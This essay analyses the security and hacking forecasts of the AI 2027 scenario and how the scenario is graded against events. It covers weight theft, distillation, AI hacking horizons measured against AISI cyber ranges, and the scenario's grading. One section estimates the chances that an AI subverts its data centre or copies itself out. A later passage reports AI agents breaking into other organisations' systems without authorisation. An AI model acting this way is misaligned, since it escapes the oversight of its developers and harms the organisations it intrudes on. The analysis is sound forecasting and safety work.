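| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 100 | 0 |

Dean also publishes the levels with decimals, so protection rises more gradually. For example, the level is 2.7 for weights in December 2025 and 3.9 for secrets in August 2027.

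Dean expected little improvement in 2025. DeepSeek was giving away models close to the best American ones, so US companies had less to protect and more to gain from letting staff use the weights freely. In his forecast, the models begin to speed up AI research in 2026, and a six-month lead over China becomes worth guarding. Dean thinks the main task at security level 3 for weights is to restrict the high-bandwidth connections out of data centres. A company can do that without changing how its offices work, so security for secrets stays at level 2.

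The rest of the increase in security happens in 2027, after China steals Agent-2 while OpenBrain's weight security is at level 3. The US government then makes the company's security a top priority, and Dean allows about 12 months to get from level 3 to level 5. China's project reaches level 4 for weight security by April, four months before OpenBrain, because it has gathered its staff and chips at one isolated site.

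Dean first assumes that 0.5 per cent of insiders are spies, roughly the share among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project, and raises the rate to 1 per cent in 2026. OpenBrain then cuts access from 2,000 people to 100, which it can do because AI systems have taken over much of the research. Dean assumes that the last spy loses access in the final cut from 200 to 100.

That assumption is generous to OpenBrain. Participants in one of Dean's workshops thought there was a 51 per cent chance that 200 researchers in a US government project would include a spy or a coerced person, even after careful selection. If every researcher carries the same risk, the chance is still 30 per cent for 100 researchers. Secrets level 5 allows only a 5 per cent chance of failure, so OpenBrain also has to prevent any spy who still has access from passing anything on. Dean expects it to do this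 by relocating researchers, cutting their networks off from the outside and using AI surveillance. He writes that these measures achieve level 5 in 2028, although his table gives the date as December 2027.

RAND warns that the secure buildings, vetted staff and separate supply chains needed for security level 5 can take years to put in place. In Dean's table, the protection of secrets rises from level 2 to level 5 in one year. His schedule depends on wartime urgency and on AI systems that do much of the security work. Without those systems, level 5 would probably come well after 2027.

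### The polls behind the forecast

Dean used anonymous polls from two sessions run through FAR.Labs, a workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. At the first session, in November 2024, 27 of the 30 participants answered.

- 21 of them (78 per cent) agreed that a state would most likely steal a US company's frontier weights before 2030, and two disagreed.
- 17 (63 per cent) agreed that no company would achieve SL5 for its weights without government help and a legal requirement or strong incentive.
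- 15 (56 per cent) rejected the claim that a government spending over $100 billion could bring a whole AI project to SL5 within six months.

The 78 per cent is the share of people who thought a theft likely, not the probability of a theft. The deadline in the poll was also almost three years later than the theft in the story. The poll supports the idea that a state will steal weights at some point, but it is weak evidence about whether this will happen by early 2027.

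Dean describes the participants as security professionals and gives no breakdown of their employers or specialities. People who attend a workshop on AI security probably take the threat more seriously than most security professionals. RAND's 2024 panel is better documented. It had 32 members, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government security specialists, but RAND asked them what protection requires, not when developers would achieve it. The workshop polls are the only survey evidence Dean offers for the dates.

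The second session, in January 2025, had ten participants and a 90 per cent response rate, so each figure is the average of about nine people's estimates.

| Event | Average estimate | AI 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The US government discovers a 2027 theft of weights within a month | 46.9% | It does |
| After discovering that China has stolen a highly capable AI, the government urgently raises security to SL5 within six months | 32.8% | It takes about 12 months |
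| A data centre on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's largest project, meets SL5 before 2028 | 41.5% | Weights reach level 5 around the end of 2027 |

Dean raised the first and third estimates because AI progresses faster in the scenario, and the government gets more involved, than he thought the participants had in mind. For the second, he kept the government's intervention but doubled its length. The writer of a single-path scenario has to choose one outcome, and can reasonably choose one with a probability a little under half. On average, though, the participants thought it more likely than not that no large data centre would reach SL5 by the end of 2027.

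### Developers' stated standards in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter security standard, ASL-3, for its new model Claude Opus 4. The standard had more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic had also begun to limit the bandwidth out of the systems that hold the weights, the step Dean expected in 2026. It called these limits preliminary and hopes eventually to make them so tight that it would detect a thief before the transfer was complete.

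Anthropic's policy at the time was to judge whether the weights were "highly protected" against attackers other than states. Its list of attackers resembles RAND's for SL3 and includes criminal groups, corporate spies and employees. It covers state-sponsored programmes only if they use broad, untargeted techniques, and it excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders whom a state has compromised. Anthropic expected that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

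*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay criticizing the company over its Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that Anthropic probably fell short of even this standard. It points out that the corporate spies on the list would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that Anthropic rents computing capacity from cloud companies. An Anthropic employee replied that the company did seem highly protected against the attackers on its list, including partners' staff with physical access to the machines, but added that this was a personal impression and that they did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' security.

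Google DeepMind uses security levels modelled on RAND's. Google DeepMind (2025) described its recommendations as the minimum that the whole field should apply to models with dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 it raised the standard for models open to serious misuse to a new "Security Level 2+". This level consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to the newsletter commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google reserves its highest level, level 4, for models that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenBrain reaches weights level 4 in August 2027, around the time it has such a model.

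Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends these levels but lets the company accept a model with less security if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, none would have to improve its security before the others did.

In their standards, both companies aim for security between RAND's SL2 and SL3, which fits Dean's figure of 2.7 for the end of 2025. But a standard only shows what a company intends to do. No public audit assigns any developer a RAND level, and RAND did not design its benchmarks for checking compliance. Dean's 2025 figure is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and outsiders will have the same difficulty checking his forecast of level 3 for December 2026.

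Known breaches give only a lower limit on how often theft happens. RAND, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, counted at least one and arguably two permanent leaks of models that were among the best of their time. It also describes Operation Aurora, an older phishing campaign that compromised trade secrets at Google and other American companies. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. Stolen ideas are even harder to trace, because a rival may have discovered the same method independently.

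Lahav and Nevo saw little sign that developers had caught up since the 2024 report. As an example, they cited a critical flaw that Meta had just announced in Llama Stack, its software for running AI models. The flaw allowed attackers to run their own code on the servers that store the weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also obtain much of a model's ability without breaking in, by sending it many questions through the public interface and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Lahav and Nevo mention the best-known allegation, OpenAI's claim in early 2025 that DeepSeek had copied its model this way. RAND attributes DeepSeek's efficiency at least partly to better algorithms, including distillation from reasoning models, but does not say whether OpenAI's claim is true.

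Bandwidth limits do little to stop distillation because the developer sends the answers out deliberately. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes, which is tiny compared with a 10-terabyte model. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how much each account can use the model, but a determined rival can open many accounts.

Neither of Dean's scales covers copying a model through its answers. A researcher who commented on AI 2027 before its release considers this omission moderately important. The researcher thinks that copying what a model learned in pretraining hardly matters for security, but that copying what it learned in reinforcement learning might matter a great deal. Dean's own forecast strengthens the objection, because he expects post-training, including reinforcement learning, to use nearly all training compute by late 2027.

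A rival can only distill a model that it can use. OpenBrain increasingly keeps its best models for its own research, which would leave China with older ones to distill. Distillation would therefore help China most in 2025 and 2026, when American companies were still selling models close to their best. It could have shortened China's six-month lag even before the theft.

### Why China steals the weights only once

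Readers of AI 2027 have also questioned why China succeeds in stealing a model only once. One called this naive, since China already has spies inside OpenBrain who know its systems. One of the scenario's authors replied that a second theft, of Agent-3 or Agent-4, was very plausible and that the choice had been a toss-up. The team decided against it mainly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much slower and harder after the first, and because China would gain less from it, being by then only two or three months behind.

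A footnote in the scenario explains the first reason. Agent-3 takes up about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes enough high-bandwidth connections that copying it would take more than three months. China could still attempt a larger operation with $1 billion and 1,000 experts, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would notice the preparations.

The bandwidth limit protects a large model better than a small one. Copying 10 terabytes in three months requires a rate of about 3.3 terabytes a month. Dean expects the best model to shrink to 5 terabytes by December 2027 as algorithms improve, and a thief could copy that in six weeks at the same rate. A thief who compressed Agent-3 to half its size before sending it would also need only six weeks. Models may also start out smaller than Dean projected. By his square-root rule, a model trained with an eighth of the compute would take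 up about 3.5 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about a month. OpenBrain would have to keep tightening the limit, and each cut would make it harder for its sites to work together.

The researcher who raised the point about distillation has become less confident in such limits for similar reasons, and now guesses that China would probably have stolen the full weights again. The intelligence agencies' confidence is also hard to reconcile with the workshop poll. Participants gave slightly less than even odds that the government would discover a theft within a month. The agencies would be more alert after losing Agent-2, but the story requires them to notice a second attempt before it starts.

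If the first theft succeeds, a second seems at least as likely as not, but the first matters more to the plot. A second theft in the summer of 2027 would temporarily remove most of OpenBrain's two-month lead, but DeepCent would still have fewer chips to run the model on and would soon fall behind again. OpenBrain's leaders would face the same choice about Agent-4, with even less time to make it.

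## How is the hacking ability of AI systems projected?

Forecasting security levels also requires forecasting the attackers' abilities. In AI 2027, AI systems do a growing share of the hacking for both countries. Dean projects their hacking ability in three steps. He extends the trend in scores on the Cybench test, then converts the scores into the length of hacking task an AI can handle. Once the test has become too easy, he ties further growth to the research speed-up. This last step starts to apply in 2027, when most of the story's decisive events happen.

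### From competition problems to a hacking horizon

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests AI on 40 problems from four professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams find and exploit a weakness in some software to obtain a secret string, the flag. The AI gets a description of the task, some files and a computer on which it can run commands, and a program checks whether it submits the right flag. The difficulty of each problem is measured by the time that the fastest human team needed to solve it. These times, which range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, were a good predictor of what AI could do in 2024. Models succeeded in most of their attempts at problems that had taken people up to 11 minutes, but without step-by-step guidance they solved none that had taken longer.

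Dean expects scores to follow a logistic curve, the S-shape that test results often trace as they approach 100 per cent. He puts the best American model at 40 per cent in December 2024 and 80 per cent in December 2025. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds (problems solved divided by problems not solved) rises by the same amount each year:

December 2024: ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6) = −0.41

December 2025: ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39

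December 2026: 1.39 + 1.80 = 3.19, or 96 per cent

He publishes 100 per cent for December 2026, which is close enough to fit a single curve, but his scores for China do not fit one. A rise from 35 to 50 per cent in 2025 would lead to 65 per cent a year later. He gives 90 per cent, so he must expect Chinese progress to speed up.

The forecast covers the best model inside a company, whether or not the public can use it. It allows ten submissions per problem and requires that the AI cost no more than the wages of people doing the same work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed the 2025 figure in November of that year. According to *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), it solved about 82 per cent of a subset of Cybench on the first try, a stricter condition than ten submissions. The subset may be easier or harder than the full set, so the comparison is approximate.

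Dean then converts scores into a hacking horizon, the time a top five-person team needs for hacking tasks that an AI completes half the time. Competition problems are better specified than real hacking tasks, so he treats solving nearly all competition problems at a given level as equivalent to solving half of all real tasks at that level. Organisers also choose problems that they know to be solvable, whereas a real team might have to try about five equally long approaches before one worked. He therefore divides by five:

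25 hours (the hardest Cybench problem) ÷ 5 = a 5-hour hacking horizon

The factor of five is a guess, and the reason for it could also justify adjusting in the opposite direction. If dead ends make a real task take five times as long as a competition problem of the same difficulty, an AI that solves 25-hour problems might handle real tasks that take a team 125 hours. Dean's lower figure makes more sense as a general discount for the messiness of real networks. The human times are also uncertain, because teams in a competition have many problems to choose from, so the time until someone solves the hardest one probably overstates the work it took.

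A constant factor changes the level of the horizon but not its growth rate. Dean's horizon for the best American model rises from 10 minutes to 50 during 2025, and from 50 minutes to 5 hours during 2026. The implied doubling times are:

2025: 12 months ÷ log₂(50 ÷ 10) ≈ 5.2 months

2026: 12 months ÷ log₂(300 ÷ 50) ≈ 4.6 months

At these rates, leaving out the division by five would put the forecast about a year ahead.

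### What happens when the test runs out

Cybench has no problem that takes longer than 25 hours to solve, so it cannot measure the models that Dean expects in 2027. He assumes that hacking ability is highly correlated with the research speed-up, so he uses the growth of the speed-up to project hacking ability.

| Date | Research speed-up (US) | Hacking horizon (US) | Doubling time since the previous date (US) | Hacking horizon (China) |
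|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.05 | 10 minutes | | 6 minutes |
| December 2025 | 1.3 | 50 minutes | 5.2 months | 12 minutes |
| December 2026 | 2 | 5 hours | 4.6 months | 2 hours |
| April 2027 | 5 | 24 hours | 1.8 months | 10 hours |
| August 2027 | 25 | 400 hours | 1 month | 100 hours |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200,000 hours | 2 weeks | 4,000 hours |

In the American figures for 2027, the horizon grows roughly as the speed-up to the power of 1.7. From April to August, for example, the speed-up grows fivefold, which implies about a 15-fold rise in the horizon, close to the 17-fold rise in the figures. The earlier figures give much higher exponents, 7.5 for 2025 and 4.2 for 2026, the years for which Dean had a test to extrapolate from. The Chinese figures for 2027 give exponents between 1.2 and 2.5. The relation therefore looks like a modelling choice.

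If the American horizon kept doubling every 4.6 months, it would reach 30 hours at the end of 2027 and 3,000 hours in the middle of 2030. Dean's horizon instead passes 3,000 hours in about October 2027 and ends that year at 200,000 hours, which is decades of work for a five-person team.

However, 200,000 hours is not excessive for a reader who accepts the speed-up. If progress in hacking sped up in proportion to AI research, a speed-up of 25 would make the horizon double at least 12 times as fast as in 2026, when the speed-up was 2 or less. The horizon would then grow more than a thousandfold from August to December, compared with 500-fold in Dean's table. Nearly all of the disagreement about hacking in late 2027 is therefore about how fast AI research will go.

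From 2027, the security forecast depends on the capability forecast, so it provides no independent support for the story. Someone who doubts that AI research will be 25 times as fast by August 2027 has no separate reason to expect a 400-hour horizon. If research were only 5 times as fast that month, Dean's table would give a horizon of 24 hours. The projections of American sabotage and of AI systems escaping control use the same horizons, so they would change too.

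Dean also converts the horizon into the number of top hackers an AI could replace. Four hundred hours for five people is 2,000 hours of work. He divides this by an 8-hour day to get 250 hackers for a day, or by a 200-hour month to get 10 hackers for a month. But he defines this measure by tasks the AI can do 95 per cent of the time, and calculates it from a horizon at which the AI succeeds only half the time. AI systems are generally more reliable on shorter tasks, so by his own definition the number should be lower.

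### The trend that the UK's AI Security Institute measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides a good check on the growth rate before 2027. It gives models self-contained hacking tasks and relates their success to the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of task models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

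Dean's April 2025 doubling times of 5.2 and 4.6 months are very close to the February estimate. They would have seemed much too short in November 2025, when the estimate was 8 months, because at that rate the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year instead of fivefold.

AISI does not know whether the results of the two newest models in that comparison were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its token limit. AISI therefore has no tasks long enough to measure where these models start to fail.

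AISI's horizons also differ from the quantity Dean forecast. AISI reports the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. The model's 50 per cent horizon is longer, because it will complete some longer tasks half the time. AISI compares models with one expert, while Dean uses a team of five top professionals. AISI's tasks are self-contained, like competition problems, while Dean's horizon covers all kinds of hacking.

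The two measures also differ in budget. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task, which would cost about $2 at the prices it paid for Claude Opus 4.5. Dean would let an AI spend as much as the human team earns, which is hundreds of dollars for a task of several hours. Growth rates are easier to compare, because these differences cancel out if they stay constant. In November 2025, AISI found the same doubling time at 50 per cent reliability as at 80 per cent.

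According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research worked with ten professional security experts to measure the horizon at a 50 per cent success rate, and found that it had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The leading models of early 2026 could complete tasks that took an expert about three hours. Dean's curve for February 2026 gives about 67 minutes for a team of five, or 5.6 hours of individual work. The models were therefore well ahead of his forecast in elapsed time but behind it in hours of labour. This makes his growth rate easier to confirm than the horizon he gives for a particular date.

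AISI sees some support for a link between hacking and other skills. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months at 80 per cent reliability, close to AISI's 4.7. This makes it more plausible that hacking and programming ability rise together, as Dean assumes. It is not evidence for his 2027 exponent, because neither organisation measured how much AI speeds up research.

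### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also has models attack simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. GPT-5.5 later completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10.

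AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. If five people could divide the work evenly, they would need 4 hours, and Dean's curve reaches a 4-hour horizon only around November 2026. A success rate of 6 in 10 about six months earlier suggests that the models were ahead of that curve. But this is a single task with no defenders, and AISI put the weaknesses there and gave the model initial access. The task is more like a long competition problem than an average real attack, so Dean's discount of five arguably applies to it too.

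AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger protection and no planted route to the target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had completed all 12 of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

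This result is harder to compare with Dean's forecast than the earlier one, because the comparison requires knowing how long a five-person team takes to solve the range. The test conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The Centre added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. The data centres in AI 2027 are a harder target than the simulated network, because people and AI systems monitor them constantly.

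AISI kept raising its forecasts of hacking ability during 2026, and the models still progressed faster than forecast, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*. In December, AISI wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration would slow, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Dean's schedule for 2026 must have looked aggressive when he published it, but it now looks about right or somewhat slow.

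Real attacks provide another kind of evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for espionage against about 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Because people did the rest, the case is better evidence of how much labour AI can save an attacker than of how long a task it can complete alone.

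### The gap between American and Chinese models

Dean's horizons imply that Chinese models' lag behind American models in hacking shrinks during 2026. He gives the best Chinese model a 12-minute horizon in December 2025, which the best American model reaches on his curve about 11 months earlier. He gives the best Chinese model a 2-hour horizon in December 2026, about 6 months after the best American model reaches that level. Interpolating between these two lags gives roughly 8 months in mid-2026.

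In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Both open-weight models tested were Chinese. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched the best closed models of February 2026 on self-contained tasks, but on the cyber ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Dean was therefore right that the gap would narrow, although his lags are slightly too long.

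AISI measured the time between release dates, while Dean compares the best models inside each country's companies. If American companies hold back strong models for longer than Chinese companies, the internal gap is wider than AISI's figure. AISI also cautions that its result may not apply to the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, outperformed GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. That is compatible with a lag of 4 to 7 months, because Mythos Preview was then only about three months old.

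With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the American horizon is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the Chinese one. Dean forecasts a ratio of 2.5 for December 2026, which would have to grow a great deal to matter in the way the story requires. At the second FAR.Labs session, he asked what ratio the United States would need in order to gain an extra month's lead within three months by sabotaging China's AI research, and the average answer was 23. In his forecast, the ratio is only 4 in August 2027 but reaches 50 by December, because the American research speed-up grows 40-fold in those four months and the Chinese one 20-fold.

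### Whether an AI could escape its developer's control

Dean also uses the hacking horizon to estimate whether an AI could take over the computers it runs on. He distinguishes three outcomes. In partial subversion, the AI controls enough computing resources to run unmonitored work, and people can regain control only by shutting the machines down completely. In full subversion, the AI controls an entire cluster, including its shutdown controls, so people would have to intervene physically. In self-exfiltration, the AI copies itself to storage outside the area its overseers intended it to stay in. The probabilities below are for the best American model.

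| Outcome | December 2025 | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial subversion | Under 1% | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Full subversion | Under 1% | Under 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Self-exfiltration | Under 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

In a session with about nine respondents, Dean asked them to imagine an AI doing research in a data centre at security level 4, and to name the hacking horizon at which it could take control of its own server. The average answer was 271 days, and for self-exfiltration it was 303 days. Dean rounds both to about a year, or 3,000 hours of work. These estimates concern whether an attempt would succeed, so the probability that an AI actually escapes also depends on whether it tries.

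Answers like these can differ by a factor of a hundred, so a median would have been more useful than an average. If eight people had answered 30 days and the ninth 2,200, the average would also have been 271 days, even though almost everyone would have expected trouble at about a tenth of that horizon. Dean publishes only the averages, so readers cannot tell how much the participants agreed.

Dean then lowers the probabilities to allow for better security. The Chinese horizon in December 2027 would imply a 50 per cent chance of self-exfiltration, but he reduces this to 10 per cent because he expects the weights to have level-5 protection by then. He goes no lower because an AI inside the data centre is well placed to notice mistakes, and because AI systems may be writing most of the security code by that time. He does not describe raising the probabilities for 2025 and 2026, when he expects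 protection to be weaker than the level 4 in the poll question. The low figures for those years are still plausible, because a horizon of a few hours is far below any threshold near a year.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI found rapid gains in the skills that self-replication requires, but an AI system with some of these skills may still be unable to escape a guarded data centre. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers without authorisation. These intrusions do not meet Dean's definition of self-exfiltration, because the agents did not copy their own model onto those computers. They are more relevant to how often AI systems will exceed the limits set for them, which Dean's probabilities leave out.

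## How is a whole scenario graded against events?

AI 2027 makes predictions about revenue, test scores, chips and much else, so an overall verdict needs a common scale. AI Futures Project uses a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario predicted. At 1, events are on schedule, and at 0.5, they are moving half as fast as predicted. It describes a four-step method in which forecasters write a concrete trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it, and then adjust the speed of the rest to match.

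Company valuations give a simple example. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, a valuation of $500 billion comes in June 2025, and OpenAI reached that figure in October. In whole months:

pace = predicted time ÷ actual time = 2 months ÷ 6 months ≈ 0.33

This calculation is only an illustration. The authors' own score for valuation was 0.44, according to Lifland's comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts. Exact dates might explain the difference. The end of June is 88 days after 3 April and the start of October is 181 days after it, which gives a score of 88/181, or 0.49. When the predicted interval is this short, a few weeks can change the score by almost half.

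### The February 2026 grades

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and judged most qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmark (SWE-bench Verified) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
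| Length of coding task (80% success) | Two published curves | Between the two | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | About 1.16 |
| Valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached in October | 0.44 |
| Research speed-up | Growth from an early-2025 estimate | Little growth from that estimate | 0.17 |
| Compute | Seven predictions | Close, except perhaps the largest run | Mostly on pace |

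The revenue score follows from Lifland's comment that revenue and valuation average 80 per cent. Both measures improved after the grading. By spring 2026, he considered valuations about on trend because they were close to AI 2027's figure of $1 trillion for April 2026.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real software bugs. The scenario expected scores to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the best score rose by only 2.5 points. Respondents to a survey on AI in 2025 were also too optimistic, predicting 88 per cent by the end of the year, when the best score was 81. A reader pointed out in a comment under AI Futures Project's post that OpenAI no longer considers the test a good measure of leading models, because some of its checks are faulty and models had seen solutions in training. Faulty checks lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, so the true shortfall could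 be larger or smaller.

### How the average depends on the weights

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the authors combined their results. Averaging by category gives between 58 and 66 per cent. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent, because seven of the 15 concern compute. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that the compute predictions were exactly on pace and that there were four equal categories:

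all 15 predictions: (7 × 1.00 + 8 × 0.53) ÷ 15 ≈ 0.75

four categories: (1.00 + 3 × 0.53) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.65

On these assumptions, everything except compute was moving at roughly half the predicted pace. Chip purchases, which were predicted well, would account for most of the difference between the two averages.

The authors prefer categories because most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of compute achieves, and they can measure that directly. Ajeya Cotra's influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive supports them. A reader of the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's post quotes Scott Alexander's review of that forecast. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of compute, but the forecast still failed because she expected algorithms to improve by 30 per cent a year and they improved by about 200 per cent. Over five years, that is the difference between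 a fourfold gain and a 240-fold one.

Averaging by category can also distort the result. The research speed-up is an educated guess, but as its own category it counts as much as all seven compute predictions combined. If it were one of four categories averaging 65 per cent, removing its score of 0.17 would raise the average to 81 per cent. The 2025 result is therefore fairly summarised as a range of about 60 to 85 per cent, with the lower half more relevant to AI capabilities.

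This range greatly affects the projected dates. In AI 2027, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing 21 and 33 months by the pace gives the adjusted dates.

| Pace | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
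| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

At 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, the projected dates were late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors then moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected the growth of training compute and research staff to slow. The adjustment illustrates a limit of using a single multiplier, which works only if events keep moving at the same fraction of the scenario's speed. The scenario speeds up sharply in 2027, and events could then fall further behind or catch up.

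### The dispute over the research speed-up

The Second Thoughts essay "Is AI 2027 coming true?" objects that the overall figure of 65 per cent gives too little attention to the research speed-up, which it calls the most important part of the forecast. It argues that the figure mostly reflects measures with a weaker connection to real-world ability, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

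Kokotajlo replied that the score of 0.17 comes mainly from a corrected starting point. When he and his colleagues wrote the scenario, they thought AI was already speeding up research somewhat in early 2025. METR then published a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. Kokotajlo and his colleagues lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their estimate for the end of that year is now about the same as their original estimate for the beginning. The speed-up therefore barely grew in 2025 if measured from the original starting point, but grew about as fast as they had predicted if measured from the corrected one.

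The correction is reasonable, but it does not put the scenario back on schedule. A quantity that reaches its assumed April 2025 level in December is about nine months late, and it stays nine months late if it then grows at the predicted rate. Lifland's account of the score is confusing. He wrote that progress was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be 0.83 of the predicted pace, but a score that high makes an overall average of 65 per cent hard to reach.

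The evidence on the speed-up was limited. In an Anthropic survey of its technical staff, the median respondent believed AI doubled their coding speed. Research as a whole speeds up less than coding, because experiments also need chips.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that revenue, which is closely related to what AI can do for customers, had by then exceeded the scenario's figures. The essay agreed that combined revenue of about $60 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic was extraordinary for such a young technology, but considered it low for systems as capable as their test scores suggested. It took this as a sign that companies struggle to put AI to use.

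Lifland's more basic objection was to the essay's claim that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect a slower, messier course make the same predictions until very advanced AI arrives. If that were true, he wrote, nothing that happened before then could favour either view. The author softened the claim to say that the two groups' predictions do not differ "much". The softened claim still limits what a good grade can prove, because a success that both groups expected is not evidence for the explosion.

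### Two curves, vague claims and easy ones

The score for coding tasks depends on which published curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of software task that AI completes four times out of five. By the end of 2025, it was moving at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the authors' April 2025 model. Against a steeper curve, which they had published on a graph containing an error, the pace was 0.66. The authors reported both numbers. They chose the central curve from the model runs that automate coding in March 2027, as the story does. That represents the story fairly, but the graph readers saw in April 2025 showed the steeper curve.

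The same problem is larger for 2026. The old model's central curve reaches a horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of the year. A curve that the authors drew by hand with their newer model reaches about a year (2,000 hours). Both curves represent a world moving at AI 2027's speed. In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, thought his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track. That is a twentieth of the lower curve's figure, so a measure that looked on pace in February may look far behind by December. Measurement error could explain part of the gap, since the authors had warned that long horizons would be hard to measure.

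Even a plain number can be uncertain. The February post gives $2.5 trillion as the leading company's valuation in 2026, but in the later discussion Lifland read the scenario as giving $3 trillion for December.

Qualitative claims leave graders more freedom. AI 2027 predicted advertisements for AI agents that could order a burrito, and its authors counted ChatGPT agent, which booked a trip in its launch animation, as a match. That seems fair. They also judged the prediction about help with biological weapons to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader objected that both companies had acted as a precaution, and that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out the need for stricter protection. Another reader asked how the authors could grade the race as closer than predicted without naming the leader. A third pointed out that nobody can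 grade a claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong.

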